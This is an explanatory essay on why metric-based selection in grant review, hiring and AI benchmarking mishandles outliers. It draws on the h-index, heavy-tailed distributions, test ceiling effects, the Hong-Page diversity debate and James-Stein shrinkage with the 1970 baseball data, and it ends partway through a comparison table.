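# Why systems that rely on metrics fail outliers, in grant review, hiring and AI evaluation

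## What counts as a metric, an outlier and a failure

A metric is a rule that gives each case a number or grade so that people can compare cases. Institutions often use metrics to choose among many people, proposals or products. Universities admit students on exam results, research agencies rank proposals by reviewers' grades, and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) compare models by the share of test questions each one gets right. The score is normally a proxy, something measurable that stands in for a goal that is hard to measure, such as a student's promise or the worth of a research idea.

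*Building less-flawed metrics* (Manheim, 2023) credits metrics with making evaluation possible and with improvements in business, medicine and education. Rohit Krishnan's essay *Spot The Outlier* criticises how they treat outliers, the cases that lie far from the bulk. Moontower Meta's *There's Gold In Them Thar Tails* applies his criticism to the University of California at Berkeley, which receives over 100,000 applications for about 10,000 places. Grades are enough to turn away the B students but are little help in choosing among tens of thousands of A students, and a stricter exam would only favour whatever it happens to test. Krishnan concludes, "If measurement is too strict, we lose out on variance," meaning the spread among candidates that leaves room for an exceptional one.

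The complaint contains several claims, some much easier to defend than others, and it uses "outlier" in more than one sense.

### From a case to a decision

A decision by metric has four steps. Someone observes a case, reduces it to features, turns the features into a score, and applies a rule to accept or reject the case. The rule is often a cut-off score above which the institution accepts.

A university committee might shortlist scientists by h-index, a measure that the physicist J. E. Hirsch proposed. A scientist's h-index is the largest number h such that h of the scientist's papers have at least h citations each. The committee looks up a publication record (observation) and keeps only the number of citations of each paper (features). If the counts are 40, 12, 9, 5, 4 and 1, only four papers have at least five citations, so the score is 4. The committee then compares this score with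 its cut-off.

The committee loses the papers' content when it reduces them to citation counts, and it loses more information when it computes the score. If the first paper had 4,000 citations instead of 40, the h-index would still be 4. Manheim adds that convenience heavily influenced the choice of features, since citation counts were easy to find in an existing database.

People who decide without a formula also lose information. Sah (1991), in *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems*, notes that a person typically extracts only part of what is relevant from limited raw data. A metric differs in that it applies the same rule to turn features into a score in every case, including cases its designers never thought of.

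### Three kinds of outlier

*What are outliers in the data?*, a page in the statistics handbook of NIST, the US standards agency, describes an outlier as an observation at an abnormal distance from the others and leaves the analyst to decide what counts as abnormal. One common convention takes the range that holds the middle half of the data and flags any value more than one and a half times the width of that range beyond either end. In the handbook's sample of 90 numbers, the middle half runs from about 430 to 742, so the upper limit is 1,211, and only the largest number, 1,441, lies above it. The calculation doesn't show whether 1,441 is valuable information or a faulty reading.

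A further distinction is between extreme but genuine members of a population and cases that belong to a different population. Foorthuis (2020), in *On the Nature and Types of Anomalies*, credits this distinction to the statisticians Barnett and Lewis, and sorts anomalies into 63 subtypes using only the properties of the data. An institution also needs to know a case's true value, which no such scheme can supply because it is usually missing from the data when the decision is due. Three kinds of outlier therefore need separate names: cases exceptional in true value, cases unusual in kind, and cases extreme in score.

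Frederick Sanger won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1958 and 1980. His work was exceptionally valuable, but his record would not have earned a high productivity score. Sydney Brenner, another laureate, recalled that Sanger published little of importance between his work on insulin in 1952 and his first paper on RNA sequencing in 1967, and then had another long gap before DNA sequencing in 1977. Brenner thought a modern committee would label such a scientist unproductive. The psychologist Adam Mastroianni gathers this and similar remarks in his newsletter, Experimental History. These remarks are winners' opinions about what might have happened, and the collection doesn't count the scientists with equally thin records who really were unproductive.

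A researcher who mainly builds datasets or software does an unusual kind of work, but may be of average merit. The h-index is still a poor measure of that merit because, as Manheim points out, datasets and software get fewer citations than their importance deserves.

Extreme scores can come from clerical error or manipulation. According to Times Higher Education's *Google Scholar’s citation errors skew h-index leaderboards*, wrong listings inflate some researchers' h-indexes, possibly without their knowledge, so an ordinary scientist can end up near the top of a ranking. In *Google Scholar is (still) doing nothing about citation manipulation* (2025), the metascience researcher Reese Richardson traced a seller who offered 100 citations for 300 dollars, and whose apparent client went from 135 citations in one year to 1,223 in the next. In *Engineering the world’s highest cited cat, Larry* (2024),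 Richardson showed how little merit a score requires by giving a grandmother's cat 132 citations and an h-index of 11. This took about an hour, using 12 computer-generated nonsense papers and 12 more that cited them. Google Scholar removed the papers a week after Larry became the world's most cited cat. Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, covers bought citations but not clerical errors, which can occur even when nobody is trying to raise a score.

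### Averages, spread and tails

Suppose a funder receives 1,000 applications and has money for 100. Reviewers grade every application, and the funder picks the 100 with the highest average grades. Each application has a true value, the good that the research would do with a grant, which nobody knows at the time. The damage from the funder's mistakes depends on how much the true values vary and how closely the average grades follow them.

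The usual measure of spread is the standard deviation, which is roughly the typical distance of a case from the average. Many quantities follow the bell curve, in which most cases are close to the average and extremes quickly become rare. About two thirds of cases lie within one standard deviation of the average. About 1 in 740 lies more than three standard deviations above it, and about 1 in a billion lies more than six above it.

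Adult height roughly follows a bell curve. Newman, in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, gives the heights of the tallest and shortest men on record as 272 and 57 centimetres, a ratio of 4.8. The populations of American towns vary far more. In the 2000 census, New York had 8 million people and Duffield, Virginia, had 52, a ratio of at least 150,000. Town sizes have a heavy-tailed distribution, which means that extreme values are much more common than under a bell curve. Many heavy-tailed distributions are close to a power law, in which the frequency of a value x is proportional to x raised to a negative power. When that power is −2, values of at least 10x are one-tenth as common as values of at least x, however large x is. Newman lists citations of papers, book sales and people's incomes among the quantities that follow power laws.

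Heavy tails can arise when factors multiply. The essay *My notes on searching for outliers* gives the example of a health programme, whose cost-effectiveness depends on the severity of the disease multiplied by the effect of the treatment and divided by its cost. If ten factors multiply, a project twice as good as average on every one of them is 1,024 times as valuable as the average project. If the same factors were added, it would be twice as valuable as average.

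The average and standard deviation describe such quantities poorly, as *The Gompertz-Zipf city size distribution and urban allometry* (2026) observes of city populations and incomes. The paper also warns against seeing power laws everywhere, because small cities do not fit the pattern and researchers disagree about the minimum city size to include.

Correlation measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 through 0 (no straight-line relation) to 1 (a perfect one). Suppose the funder's scores have a correlation of 0.5 with true value, and both follow a bell curve. On average, about 32 of the 100 truly best applications would then be among the winners, compared with 10 if the funder drew lots.

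### Two errors and what they cost

The other 68 of the best 100 are false negatives, good cases that the funder rejects. Their places go to 68 false positives, poorer cases that it accepts. Because the number of grants is fixed, every wrong acceptance means a wrong rejection. For outliers, the errors that matter are rejecting an exceptional case and accepting an extreme scorer who is not exceptional.

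An organisation without a fixed number of places can make fewer errors of one kind by accepting more of the other. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1984) compares hierarchies, in which a project must pass one level after another, with polyarchies, in which several units decide independently and any of them can approve it. Polyarchies accept a larger share of both good and bad projects. For example, if two judges each approve 80% of good projects and 30% of bad ones, and their mistakes are independent, requiring both to approve lets through 64% of good projects and 9% of bad ones. Requiring only one approval lets through 96% and 51%. Sah and Stiglitz's later paper, *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988), calls rejecting a good project a Type I error and approving a bad one a Type II error, and studies the same trade-off in committees.

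Book publishing resembles a polyarchy because an author needs only one publisher to say yes. Four publishers turned down the first Harry Potter novel, which was on offer for an advance of 5,000 dollars (Fisher, 2011, *How to spot exceptional talent*), but its author could still try others. A scientist rejected by the only large funder in a field has no comparable alternative.

The loss from missing an exceptional case depends on how heavy the tail of the distribution is. The table shows this loss for the 1,000 applications under two assumptions. In the bell-curve column, true values average 100 with a standard deviation of 10. In the heavy-tailed column, the best application is worth 1,000, the second 500, the third 333, and so on down to 1. A "middling" application is one from the middle of the ranking, and losses are shares of the total value of the best 100 applications.

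| | Bell curve | Heavy tail |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the best application | about 132 | 1,000 |
| Share of all value in the best 100 | 12% | 69% |
| Loss from funding a middling application instead of the best | 0.3% | 19% |
| Loss from funding a middling application instead of the 100th best | 0.1% | 0.2% |

The heavy-tailed column is plausible for research and invention. Scherer and Harhoff (2000), in *Technology Policy for a World of Skew-Distributed Outcomes*, found that the top 10% of cases in their samples earned 48% to 93% of all returns. They conclude that a technology programme with many failures may still be a good one, and that attention should go to its few big successes. They also found that luck does not average out even over many projects, so a funder's record of successes is weak evidence of skill in choosing projects.

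Mastroianni calls a problem strong-link if the best cases determine the result and weak-link if the worst cases do. Venture capital is strong-link, because one enormous success pays for many bankruptcies. Food safety is weak-link, because one poisonous product can kill, so it makes sense for an inspector to reject some harmless cheese. Krishnan, in Strange Loop Canon's *Illegible Medicis And Hunting For Outliers*, contrasts Warren Buffett, who tries never to lose money, with the start-up investor Y Combinator, which accepts many losers so as not to miss the rare winner. In other settings neither extreme matters much. Moontower Meta gives the example of a supermarket, which gains almost nothing from hiring the fastest grocery bagger in the world.

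Mastroianni calls science a strong-link problem and blames peer review for treating it as a weak-link one. A reader of Experimental History objected that much of science answers small practical questions, such as whether a common drug works, and that the average quality of studies matters for those questions. The objection seems right, and it means that one funder can face both kinds of problem in different programmes. Mastroianni is more convincing when he says that people notice bad published work but cannot see the good work that never got funding. An institution that learns only from visible mistakes will therefore tend to tighten its rules.

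### Three strengths of the claim

The weak claim is that every metric errs on some outliers. One counterexample for each metric is enough to support it, and counterexamples are easy to find. For example, a researcher's h-index can stay at 4 whether one of their papers has 40 citations or 4,000. But every imperfect metric also errs on some ordinary cases, and so do people, so the weak claim gives no reason to change anything.

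The middle claim is that metrics err more on outliers than on ordinary cases. A list of famous rejections cannot establish this, since it leaves out the ordinary cases. That requires error rates for both groups, with true value measured by something other than the score, and the answer will depend on what counts as an error. In the funder's case, with a correlation of 0.5, an application at the edge of the true top 100 has a 23% chance of a grant, and the best of the 1,000 has a 65% chance. The best application is therefore less likely to be wrongly rejected, but the expected loss of value from rejecting it can still be greater. If the scores order applications equally well under the heavy tail, a 35% chance of rejecting the best one loses, on average, nearly 7% of the value a perfect choice would yield. These figures also assume that scoring errors are no larger for odd applications than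 for familiar ones, which a defender of the middle claim would dispute.

The strong claim is that metrics do worse on outliers than the alternatives, such as expert judgement, a lottery or smaller grants for more people. Testing it requires comparing methods on the same or similar cases, as in the long dispute over formulas and human judgement. Human judgement also misses outliers, as when publishers turned down Harry Potter. Some misses can't be avoided by any method. Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf argue in *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation* that a start-up's chances are unknowable until someone invests. A fair test would also have to follow the rejected cases, but a rejected project has no results to compare unless another funder supported it.

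## Why a general rule or score misfits unusual cases

Aristotle argued more than two thousand years ago that general laws fail unusual cases. In *Of equity*, a chapter of his *Nicomachean Ethics*, he writes that laws have to be general, but that on some matters no general statement is correct. Lawmakers therefore write down what holds in most cases, knowing that it will be wrong in others. Aristotle blames neither the law nor the lawmaker for these errors, because he thinks they come from the variety of human affairs. When an exception turns up, he says, it is right to correct the law as the lawmaker would have done if present. He calls this correction equity and compares it to the lead ruler that masons working in the style of Lesbos bent to the shape of each stone.

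A cut-off score is also a general rule that suits most cases. Aristotle's remedy requires someone who notices the exception and knows what the rule is for. An admissions clerk who receives only a list of scores may know what the cut-off is for but has no way to tell which applicants are exceptions.

In *Rules and the Rule of Law*, the legal scholar Frederick Schauer (1991) treats a rule as a generalisation that serves a purpose. A minimum driving age of 16, for example, is meant to keep irresponsible drivers off the road. It is over-inclusive because it bans careful 15-year-olds (false negatives, in selection terms) and under-inclusive because it lets reckless 17-year-olds drive (false positives). Schauer adds that even a rule that fits perfectly today may misfit circumstances that nobody could have imagined when it was made.

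On Schauer's account, people follow a rule when they take it as a reason to decide a certain way even where it gives the wrong result, so having rules means accepting some wrong results. An official who treats the driving age as a rule of thumb, and sets it aside whenever it defeats its purpose, is not really following a rule.

Schauer still defends keeping such rules, because officials who are free to make exceptions will make mistakes of their own and may underestimate how often. He asks whether it can be immoral to prefer a procedure that makes six mistakes in a thousand decisions to one that makes ten, even if some of the six are obvious. He also points out that rules determine who may decide, a theme of his book *Playing by the Rules* (1991). Many people would not want a police officer to wiretap without a court order, even if the officer had good reasons. Similarly, whether a grant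 officer may fund a low-scoring project is partly a question of authority. For Schauer, whether rules are best depends on who would decide without them and in what setting.

Schauer measures the harm of mistakes by their frequency multiplied by their seriousness, so a rule that makes six mistakes can do more harm than discretion that makes ten. Suppose an ordinary mistake does 1 unit of harm and rejecting an exceptional case does 50. If the rule's six mistakes include one exceptional case, they do 55 units of harm, while ten ordinary mistakes do 10. Discretion does less harm here only if it accepts the exceptional case, and whether people who override scores do so is an empirical question.

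Schauer also describes a compromise, which he thinks American judges already practise. They follow the rule unless a quick look turns up a strong reason not to. This works for obvious exceptions, such as a guide dog at a restaurant with a "no dogs" rule. It would do little to help a scientist like Sanger during one of the long gaps when he looked unproductive, because a quick look would miss his merit.

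### What a single number leaves out

As with the h-index, very different cases can get the same score. Suppose a funder marks proposals out of 10 for originality and for feasibility, and averages the two marks. Proposals with marks of 5 and 5, 9 and 1, and 1 and 9 all score 5. Someone who sees only the average cannot tell an original proposal that will probably fail from a safe, unoriginal one. The score is also unaffected by anything the funder did not mark, such as whether the team would share its data.

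These omissions do limited harm in typical cases, because good qualities tend to go together. Suppose an employer values two skills equally but tests only one, and the skills both follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.8. Among people with an average test score, about two thirds are within 0.6 standard deviations of the average on the untested skill, so the test is a fair guide to both skills for them. But the test also gives an average rating to someone who is average on the tested skill and three standard deviations above average on the other, which is five times the typical error.

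The example gives some support to the claim that metrics err more on outliers than on ordinary cases, but only for cases that are unusual in kind. A designer can safely leave out a feature only as long as the usual correlation holds, and unusual cases often break it. Someone who is exceptional at both skills is unusual only in degree, and still gets a high score.

Features that a metric omits can also get worse over time. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth examines a model by the AI researchers Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell in which someone maximises a proxy that covers only some of the features that matter. Resources are limited, so more of one feature eventually means less of another. When the proxy reaches its maximum, every omitted feature is at its lowest possible value, because any resources still devoted to it could have raised the proxy instead. Neth's example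 is a university department that maximises its number of publications and floods journals with variations of the same paper.

Even under this result, maximising a proxy can sometimes improve on the starting point. In Neth's numerical example, true value is the sum of two features, x and y, and resources allow any combination where 2ˣ + 2ʸ is at most 20. The best choice is about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. Maximising x alone gives 4.25 of x and none of y, for a total of 4.25. That is a loss for someone who started with 3 of each (a total of 6), but a small gain for someone who started with 2 of each (a total of 4). A crude publication target could therefore improve a weak department and damage a good one, and in both it would displace work that isn't counted.

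### Where the evidence is thinnest

Institutions usually check a metric by comparing past scores with later results, and most past cases are ordinary. Suppose a university has records of 10,000 students whose scores follow a bell curve. About 6,800 of them are within one standard deviation of the average, and only 13 or 14 are more than three standard deviations above it. If half the students in each group succeed, the university can estimate the success rate of the middle group to within about 1 percentage point, but that of the top group only to within about 26 points. It would therefore know very little about how well its metric works for extreme scorers.

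Some unusual kinds of cases may be missing from the records. If one applicant in 1,000 has a particular unusual background, a sample of 1,000 applicants has a 37% chance of including nobody with that background. A larger sample does not solve the problem if the university looks only at overall accuracy. If 1% of applicants are unusual, a metric that judges 90% of ordinary applicants correctly and every unusual one incorrectly is still right 89.1% of the time. Only a separate error rate for the unusual group would reveal the failure, and someone has to think of that group before they can calculate its error rate.

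### The top of the scale

A test that measures the right thing can still fail to distinguish between extreme cases. In a ceiling effect, strong candidates of very different ability get the same top score because the scale goes no higher. This happens with exams for schoolchildren, and with AI benchmarks once systems answer nearly every question correctly.

A test's estimates of ability become less precise well before anyone gets a perfect score. In the Rasch model, a standard model in test design, the chance of a right answer depends only on the difference between a person's ability and the question's difficulty. Someone whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance, and each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The table applies the model to a test of 40 equally difficult questions. Its last column gives the standard error, the typical size of the error in estimating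 ability from the answers.

| Ability above question difficulty | Chance of a right answer | Expected score out of 40 | Chance of full marks | Standard error of the ability estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 20.0 | practically 0 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 88% | 35.2 | 0.6% | 0.49 |
| 3 | 95% | 38.1 | 14% | 0.74 |
| 4 | 98% | 39.3 | 48% | 1.19 |

A question gives the most information about people who have an even chance of getting it right. If a candidate is almost certain to answer correctly, a right answer adds little. Moving from ability 0 to ability 1 raises the expected score by more than 9 marks, but moving from 3 to 4 raises it by just over 1, so one careless mistake can hide the difference between a candidate at 3 and one at 4. Scores are similarly imprecise for very weak candidates, who get nearly everything wrong.

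An examiner would need about 221 questions of the same kind to measure someone at ability 3 as precisely as the 40 questions measure someone at ability 0. Replacing the 40 questions with 40 that are three units harder lowers the standard error at ability 3 from 0.74 to 0.32, but raises it at ability 0 from 0.32 to 0.74. No fixed test of moderate length is precise for everyone, so some computerised tests choose each question based on earlier answers.

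The main evidence that a harder scale reveals something useful comes from the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which the psychologist Julian Stanley founded at Johns Hopkins University in 1971. Stanley's team took children of about 12 or 13 who were already near the top of ordinary school tests and gave them the SAT, an American college entrance exam for students about four years older. On its mathematics section, which runs from 200 to 800, a score of about 390 put a child of that age in the top 1%, and a score of 700 put the child in roughly the top 1 in 10,000. The SAT spread children with similar scores on ordinary tests over more than half of its range.

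Wai, Lubinski and Benbow (2005), in *Creativity and Occupational Accomplishments Among Intellectually Precocious Youths*, followed 1,975 participants from the top 1% for 20 years, until about age 33. Differences in SAT scores within that 1% predicted who earned a doctorate, a high income, a patent, or tenure at a top-50 American university. Makel and colleagues (2016), in *When Lightning Strikes Twice*, studied 259 people whom a separate talent search at Duke University had placed in the top 1 in 10,000. By age 40, 37% of them had doctorates, compared with about 2% of American adults, and 9% held patents.

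These results count against the common belief that differences in ability stop mattering above some threshold. They are weaker evidence that the test score alone identifies future achievers. High scorers often got advanced courses and encouragement because of their scores, and this help may have contributed to their later success. Even in the Duke group, more than 90% held no patent. A harder test also extends the scale only for the abilities the SAT measures, so it doesn't help children who are exceptional in other ways.

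### One ranking for everyone

The physicist Michael Nielsen argues that any widely used metric suppresses useful diversity, however well designed it is. He accepts that every committee uses some metric, if only implicitly, but thinks science should use many different ones. Suppose 1,000 people want to work on a quantum theory of gravity and there is money for 50. The solution might depend on the mathematics of random processes, which nobody yet connects with the problem. The few experts in that field would score badly on a measure of suitability, so a funder who chose the 50 highest scorers would miss them, while a random choice of 50 might include one.

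The chance of including such an expert depends on how many there are. If there are five, all outside the top 50, a random choice of 50 includes at least one about 23% of the time. Nielsen also mentions a mixture, such as the 40 highest scorers and 10 people chosen at random, which would include at least one about 5% of the time. Both methods improve on choosing the top 50, which would include none, but the fully random choice excludes nearly all of the top scorers and still usually misses all five experts. Funders with different metrics might do better, since an expert who scores badly on one could score well on another.

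Nielsen adds that errors in a shared metric affect the whole system. The same concern applies to employers who buy the same screening tool. A shared metric can also discourage new fields. Nielsen cites Qatar University, which paid staff 3,000 rials (about 820 dollars) for each point of impact factor of the journal they published in. Impact factor measures how often other papers cite a journal's articles. Journals in an emerging field usually start with low impact factors, so researchers there would earn less for equally good work.

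Nielsen relies on Hong and Page's *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004) for the claim that random choice can beat choice by score. Hong and Page simulated problem solvers looking for the highest value on a circle of 2,000 points, where each point had a random value between 0 and 100. Each solver searches using three different numbers. A solver with the numbers 1, 4 and 11 checks the point 1 step ahead, then 4, then 11, moves whenever it finds a higher value, and stops when none of the three leads to one. In a group, the next solver continues from where the last one stopped, until no solver can find a higher value.

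With numbers between 1 and 12, there are 1,320 possible solvers. Hong and Page compared the ten that did best alone with ten chosen at random. Over 50 trials, the group of best solvers averaged 92.56 and the random group 94.53. The best solvers tended to share the same numbers, so they got stuck in the same places. With groups of 20, the random group's lead shrank to about 0.9 points. Choosing at random also reduced individual ability very little. In one run, the best solver scored 87.3 alone and the worst 84.3, a much narrower range than most funders or employers face.

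A theorem accompanies the simulation. It assumes that:

- no solver ever makes a solution worse;
- no solver finds the best solution from every starting point;
- for every solution except the best one, some solver can move on from it;
- one solver is better on average than all the others.

Under these conditions, there is some group size at which a random group outperforms an equally large group of the top performers from a bigger random sample. The proof makes both the group and the sample very large. A large enough random group will contain every type of solver, so it always finds the best solution. The top performers in a large enough sample will all be copies of the single best solver, so they get stuck at the same points.

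The mathematician Abigail Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, objects that Hong and Page's theorem is close to trivial. Once a missing condition is added (different solutions must have different values), it amounts to the observation that everyone together does better than one member alone. The theorem also requires multiple copies of each solver. Her example compares 50 random draws from six types of solver with the best 50 of 10,000 draws, which would almost certainly be 50 copies of the same solver. Employers cannot copy applicants, so she concludes that the theorem has no bearing on hiring. She also reran the simulation with groups chosen to be as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's measure. These groups did worse than the median random group, which suggested to her that the benefit comes from randomness.

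*Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (Grim, Singer and colleagues, 2019) summarises the replies to Thompson. Page answered in 2015 that the missing condition is easy to supply, and that there are diverse groups that regularly beat random ones. Grim and colleagues also repeated the simulation on 1,000 circles with groups of nine, and the random group won in 97.6% of runs. The simulation result therefore holds, but they criticise its interpretation. Because the values on each circle are random, the "best" solvers are merely lucky, and a solver that does well on one circle is no more likely than others to do well on the next. When the researchers made neighbouring values similar, so that skill carried over from one problem to another, groups of experts typically outperformed more diverse groups.

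*Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) rejects Page's reply and derives an opposite theorem, "ability trumps diversity", from revised assumptions. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that these models give no reliable evidence of when. Nielsen takes the Hong-Page theorem to cover any metric, but the theorem doesn't support a claim that broad. It gives a funder no reason to expect that 50 people chosen at random from 1,000 real physicists would do better than the top 50.

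Another result gives stronger support to part of his case. In *Team Performance with Test Scores*, Kleinberg and Raghu (2015) show that whether you can choose a good team by testing candidates separately and taking the highest scorers depends on how the members' contributions combine. If a team's output is the sum of what its members produce, as when people pack boxes, ranking candidates by expected individual output gives the best possible team.

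Ranking candidates by average performance can fail badly when only the team's best result counts. For example, a team might have ten places and two kinds of candidate to choose from. Steady candidates always produce 1.01. Risky ones produce 100 with a probability of 1% and otherwise nothing, so their average is 1. Ranking by average selects ten steady candidates, whose best result is 1.01, while the best result of ten risky candidates is 9.56 on average. In general, the expected best result of a team chosen by average performance can be lower than that of the best possible team by a factor as large as the number of places.

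A different individual test avoids most of this loss. Kleinberg and Raghu score each candidate by the expected best result of several independent attempts, one for each place on the team. In the example, a steady candidate scores 1.01 and a risky one 9.56, so a team chosen by this test consists of risky candidates. They prove that the best possible team, whatever its size, is never more than 30 times as good as the team chosen this way. That guarantee is loose, but there is no such limit when candidates are chosen by average performance. They interpret the new score as a measure of potential. For grants or start-ups, where one success can outweigh many failures, a score can therefore favour exceptional cases if it measures how good a candidate's best outcome might be. The result doesn't show how a funder would estimate that from a proposal, and it assumes that candidates succeed or fail independently.

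When a team's value lies in the number of different perspectives its members bring, no test that scores candidates individually can reliably pick a good team. Kleinberg and Raghu prove this using clusters of candidates who know nearly the same things. Suppose there are ten places, and each candidate knows ten topics out of a cluster of eleven. Ten people from the same cluster cover at most 11 topics between them, while ten people from different clusters cover 100. For any way of scoring candidates individually, there is some pool of applicants in which the ten highest scorers all come from one cluster, even though ten people from different clusters were available. This can happen because individual scores don't account for who else is on the team, which determines how much each candidate adds. A committee can do much better by choosing people one at a time and always taking whoever adds the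 most new topics. This guarantees at least 63% of the best possible coverage, provided that the committee knows which topics each candidate would bring.

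## How estimates tuned for average accuracy treat exceptional people

A candidate's score reflects luck as well as merit. Statisticians often correct for luck by shrinkage, which means moving each estimate towards the group average. Shrinkage makes estimates more accurate on average, but it can make them less accurate for exceptional people.

### Eighteen baseball players

The best-known example is from 1970 baseball. *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations* (Efron and Morris, 1975) used the early-season batting averages of 18 professional players, and nothing else, to predict each player's average over the rest of the season. A batting average is the share of a player's attempts, called at-bats, that are hits. Each player had 45 at-bats at that point, so one with 18 hits had an average of .400. The mean for the 18 players was .265.

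A player's own early average is an unreliable predictor because 45 at-bats is a small sample. If all 18 players had been equally good, chance alone would have given their early averages a standard deviation of about .066. The actual figure was about .070, so most of the variation in their early averages was probably luck.

Shrinkage uses this comparison. The formula is

estimate = x + (M − x) / (1 + s²)

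where x is the player's early average and M is the group mean. The quantity s² is the variance of true ability (its standard deviation squared) divided by the variance of the noise. If s² is 0, the players are all equally good and everyone's estimate is M. If s² is 1, each estimate moves halfway to the mean, and if s² is very large, it hardly moves.

Efron and Morris estimated s² at about 0.26, which moves every player's early batting average 79% of the way towards the mean, however good or bad it was. Roberto Clemente had the highest average, .400, which was .135 above the mean. Subtracting 79% of that gap gives about .293. Efron and Morris got .290 because they first converted the averages to a scale on which the noise is about equal for all players.

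Clemente hit .346 over the rest of the season, so his early average was .054 too high and the shrunken estimate was .056 too low. Shrinkage failed in his case, but the early average was not meaningfully better. The two errors differ by only .002, while the .346 itself, based on 367 at-bats, has a typical error of about .025 as a measure of his ability.

*The Future of Indirect Evidence* (Efron, 2010) uses the term "Clemente problem" to describe how a low total error can hide poor estimates of genuinely unusual cases. Efron and Morris knew from earlier seasons that Clemente was exceptional and included him to test the method on an extreme case.

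Thurman Munson, by contrast, hit only .178 early on, then .316 for the rest of the season, the second-best average of the 18 players. Shrinking his early average toward the group's raised his estimate to .244 and roughly halved the error. Shrinkage therefore hurts exceptional people only when their scores already show that they are exceptional, and it helps those whose early scores were low because of bad luck.

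### Why the total error falls

Efron and Morris measured total error by adding up the squares of the players' errors. Shrinkage reduced the total from 17.56 for the raw averages to 5.01 and gave a better estimate for 15 of the 18 players. *Limiting the Shrinkage for the Exceptional by Objective Robust Bayesian Analysis* (Pericchi and Perez, 2026) reports that even predicting .265 for everyone, which ignores individual performance, would have produced a total error only 13% higher than that of shrinkage and less than a third of that of the raw averages.

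Such gains extend beyond baseball. Willard James and Charles Stein proved in 1961 that shrinkage has a lower expected total squared error than the raw scores, whatever the true values are, if the noise is independent from case to case and follows a bell curve with the same known spread. The theorem requires at least three cases, or four if the estimates move towards the cases' own average. Efron's chapter *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator* sets out the proof.

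The gain comes from a trade between two kinds of error. Measure everything in standard deviations of the noise, and let d be a player's true distance from the group mean. The raw score has an expected squared error of 1, all of it from luck. If the estimate keeps a share k of the observed distance from the mean, its expected squared error is

k² + (1 − k)²d²

The first term is the error from the luck that remains in the estimate, and the second is the error from pulling the estimate away from the player's true value. With k = 0.21, as in the baseball data, the total error is 0.04 for an exactly average player, 0.67 for one with d = 1, and 2.55 for one with d = 2.

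The two methods are expected to do equally well at about d = 1.24. Shrinkage is expected to do worse than the raw score for players whose true ability is below about .184 or above about .346. Clemente's later average was almost exactly at the upper limit, which fits with his two estimates being almost equally accurate. If true abilities follow a bell curve with the spread that Efron and Morris estimated, only about 1 player in 60 lies outside the two limits.

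The further someone is from the group average, the more accuracy they lose when estimates are shrunk toward it. *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator* reports 1,000 simulations of ten cases, nine with true values between −0.81 and 1.89 and one with a true value of 4. Shrinkage reduced the average total error from 10.12 to 8.13 but nearly doubled the outlier's error, from 1.08 to 2.04.

An institution judged on its average result has good reason to accept larger errors for exceptional people in exchange for a lower average error. *Bayes, Oracle Bayes and Empirical Bayes* (Efron, 2019) gives the example of an insurance actuary setting next year's rates, who could benefit from a 40% cut in average error even if the data mixed traffic accidents with flood claims. Nobody would want to estimate a single claim from that mixture. An applicant also has only one case, and gains nothing from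 better estimates of other people.

In *The Philosophical Significance of Stein's Paradox*, Vassend, Sober and Fitelson argue that the choice between shrinking estimates and using the raw figures depends on the goal as well as the evidence. Given the same evidence, their "Ms. Multi-Tasker", who wants the lowest total error over several problems, should shrink her estimates, while "Mr. One-at-a-Timer", who cares about each problem separately, should use the raw figures.

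An institution sees an applicant's score and has to estimate the ability behind it. If abilities follow the assumed bell curve, the best estimate for any score, including the highest, is one shrunk toward the group's average, because most people with very high scores have also been lucky. A high scorer has a stronger objection to this adjustment if abilities don't follow that curve or if the institution has chosen the wrong comparison group.

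The James–Stein theorem does not help a statistician choose that group. Vassend and colleagues repeat an example in which a statistician adds the percentage of foreign cars in Chicago to the 18 batting averages. Shrinking all 19 numbers towards their common mean still lowers the expected total error, though cars have nothing to do with baseball. If 40% of a sample of cars are foreign, the estimate moves down towards the mean of 27%. If the statistician recorded the 60% that are domestic instead, that estimate would also move down, and the two estimates would add up to less than 100%. A lower total error is therefore not evidence that the group is informative about a particular member.

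Total squared error also doesn't depend on how an estimate will be used. *Rejoinder* (Efron, 2010) recasts the 18 batting averages as the cure rates of 18 experimental drugs for a terrible disease. Lowering the best drug's estimate from .400 to .294 (the figure from a slightly different calculation) then looks less attractive, because doctors might abandon a drug that works. A research funder similarly risks rejecting its best proposal if the proposals' values are heavy-tailed.

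### Shrinking extreme cases less

Efron and Morris proposed a remedy they called limited translation, which applies ordinary shrinkage but never moves an estimate more than a fixed distance from the raw score. Players near the mean never reach the limit, so they keep their ordinary shrinkage estimates. With a limit of one standard deviation of the noise, .066, Clemente's estimate cannot fall below .334. According to *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator*, the limit is expected to lose only about 10% of the advantage that shrinkage has over raw scores.

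Efron and Morris tried two limits on the baseball data. The looser one, a little under one standard deviation, also gave Clemente .334, and total error was 10% lower than with full shrinkage. The tighter one, 0.68 standard deviations, gave him .351, very close to his later average, but total error was 16% higher than with full shrinkage. Its advantage is that it reduces the worst-case expected squared error for a single player from 4.6 times that of the raw score, under full shrinkage, to about 1.5 times.

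Pericchi and Perez instead replace the bell curve for ability with heavy-tailed distributions. Under a bell curve, an exceptional hitter is so improbable that most of any high score is treated as luck. Under one of the heavy-tailed distributions, the Cauchy, scores near the mean shrink toward it about as much as they do under the bell curve. As a score gets further from the mean, the correction first grows and then falls, until the group has almost no effect on the estimate.

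The table compares the methods for the players with the four highest and two lowest early averages. The limited-translation column uses the looser limit, and the last row gives each method's total squared error for all 18 players as a percentage of the error under ordinary shrinkage.

| Player | First 45 at-bats | Ordinary shrinkage | Limited translation | Cauchy | Rest of season |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
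| Clemente | .400 | .290 | .334 | .314 | .346 |
| Robinson | .378 | .286 | .313 | .301 | .298 |
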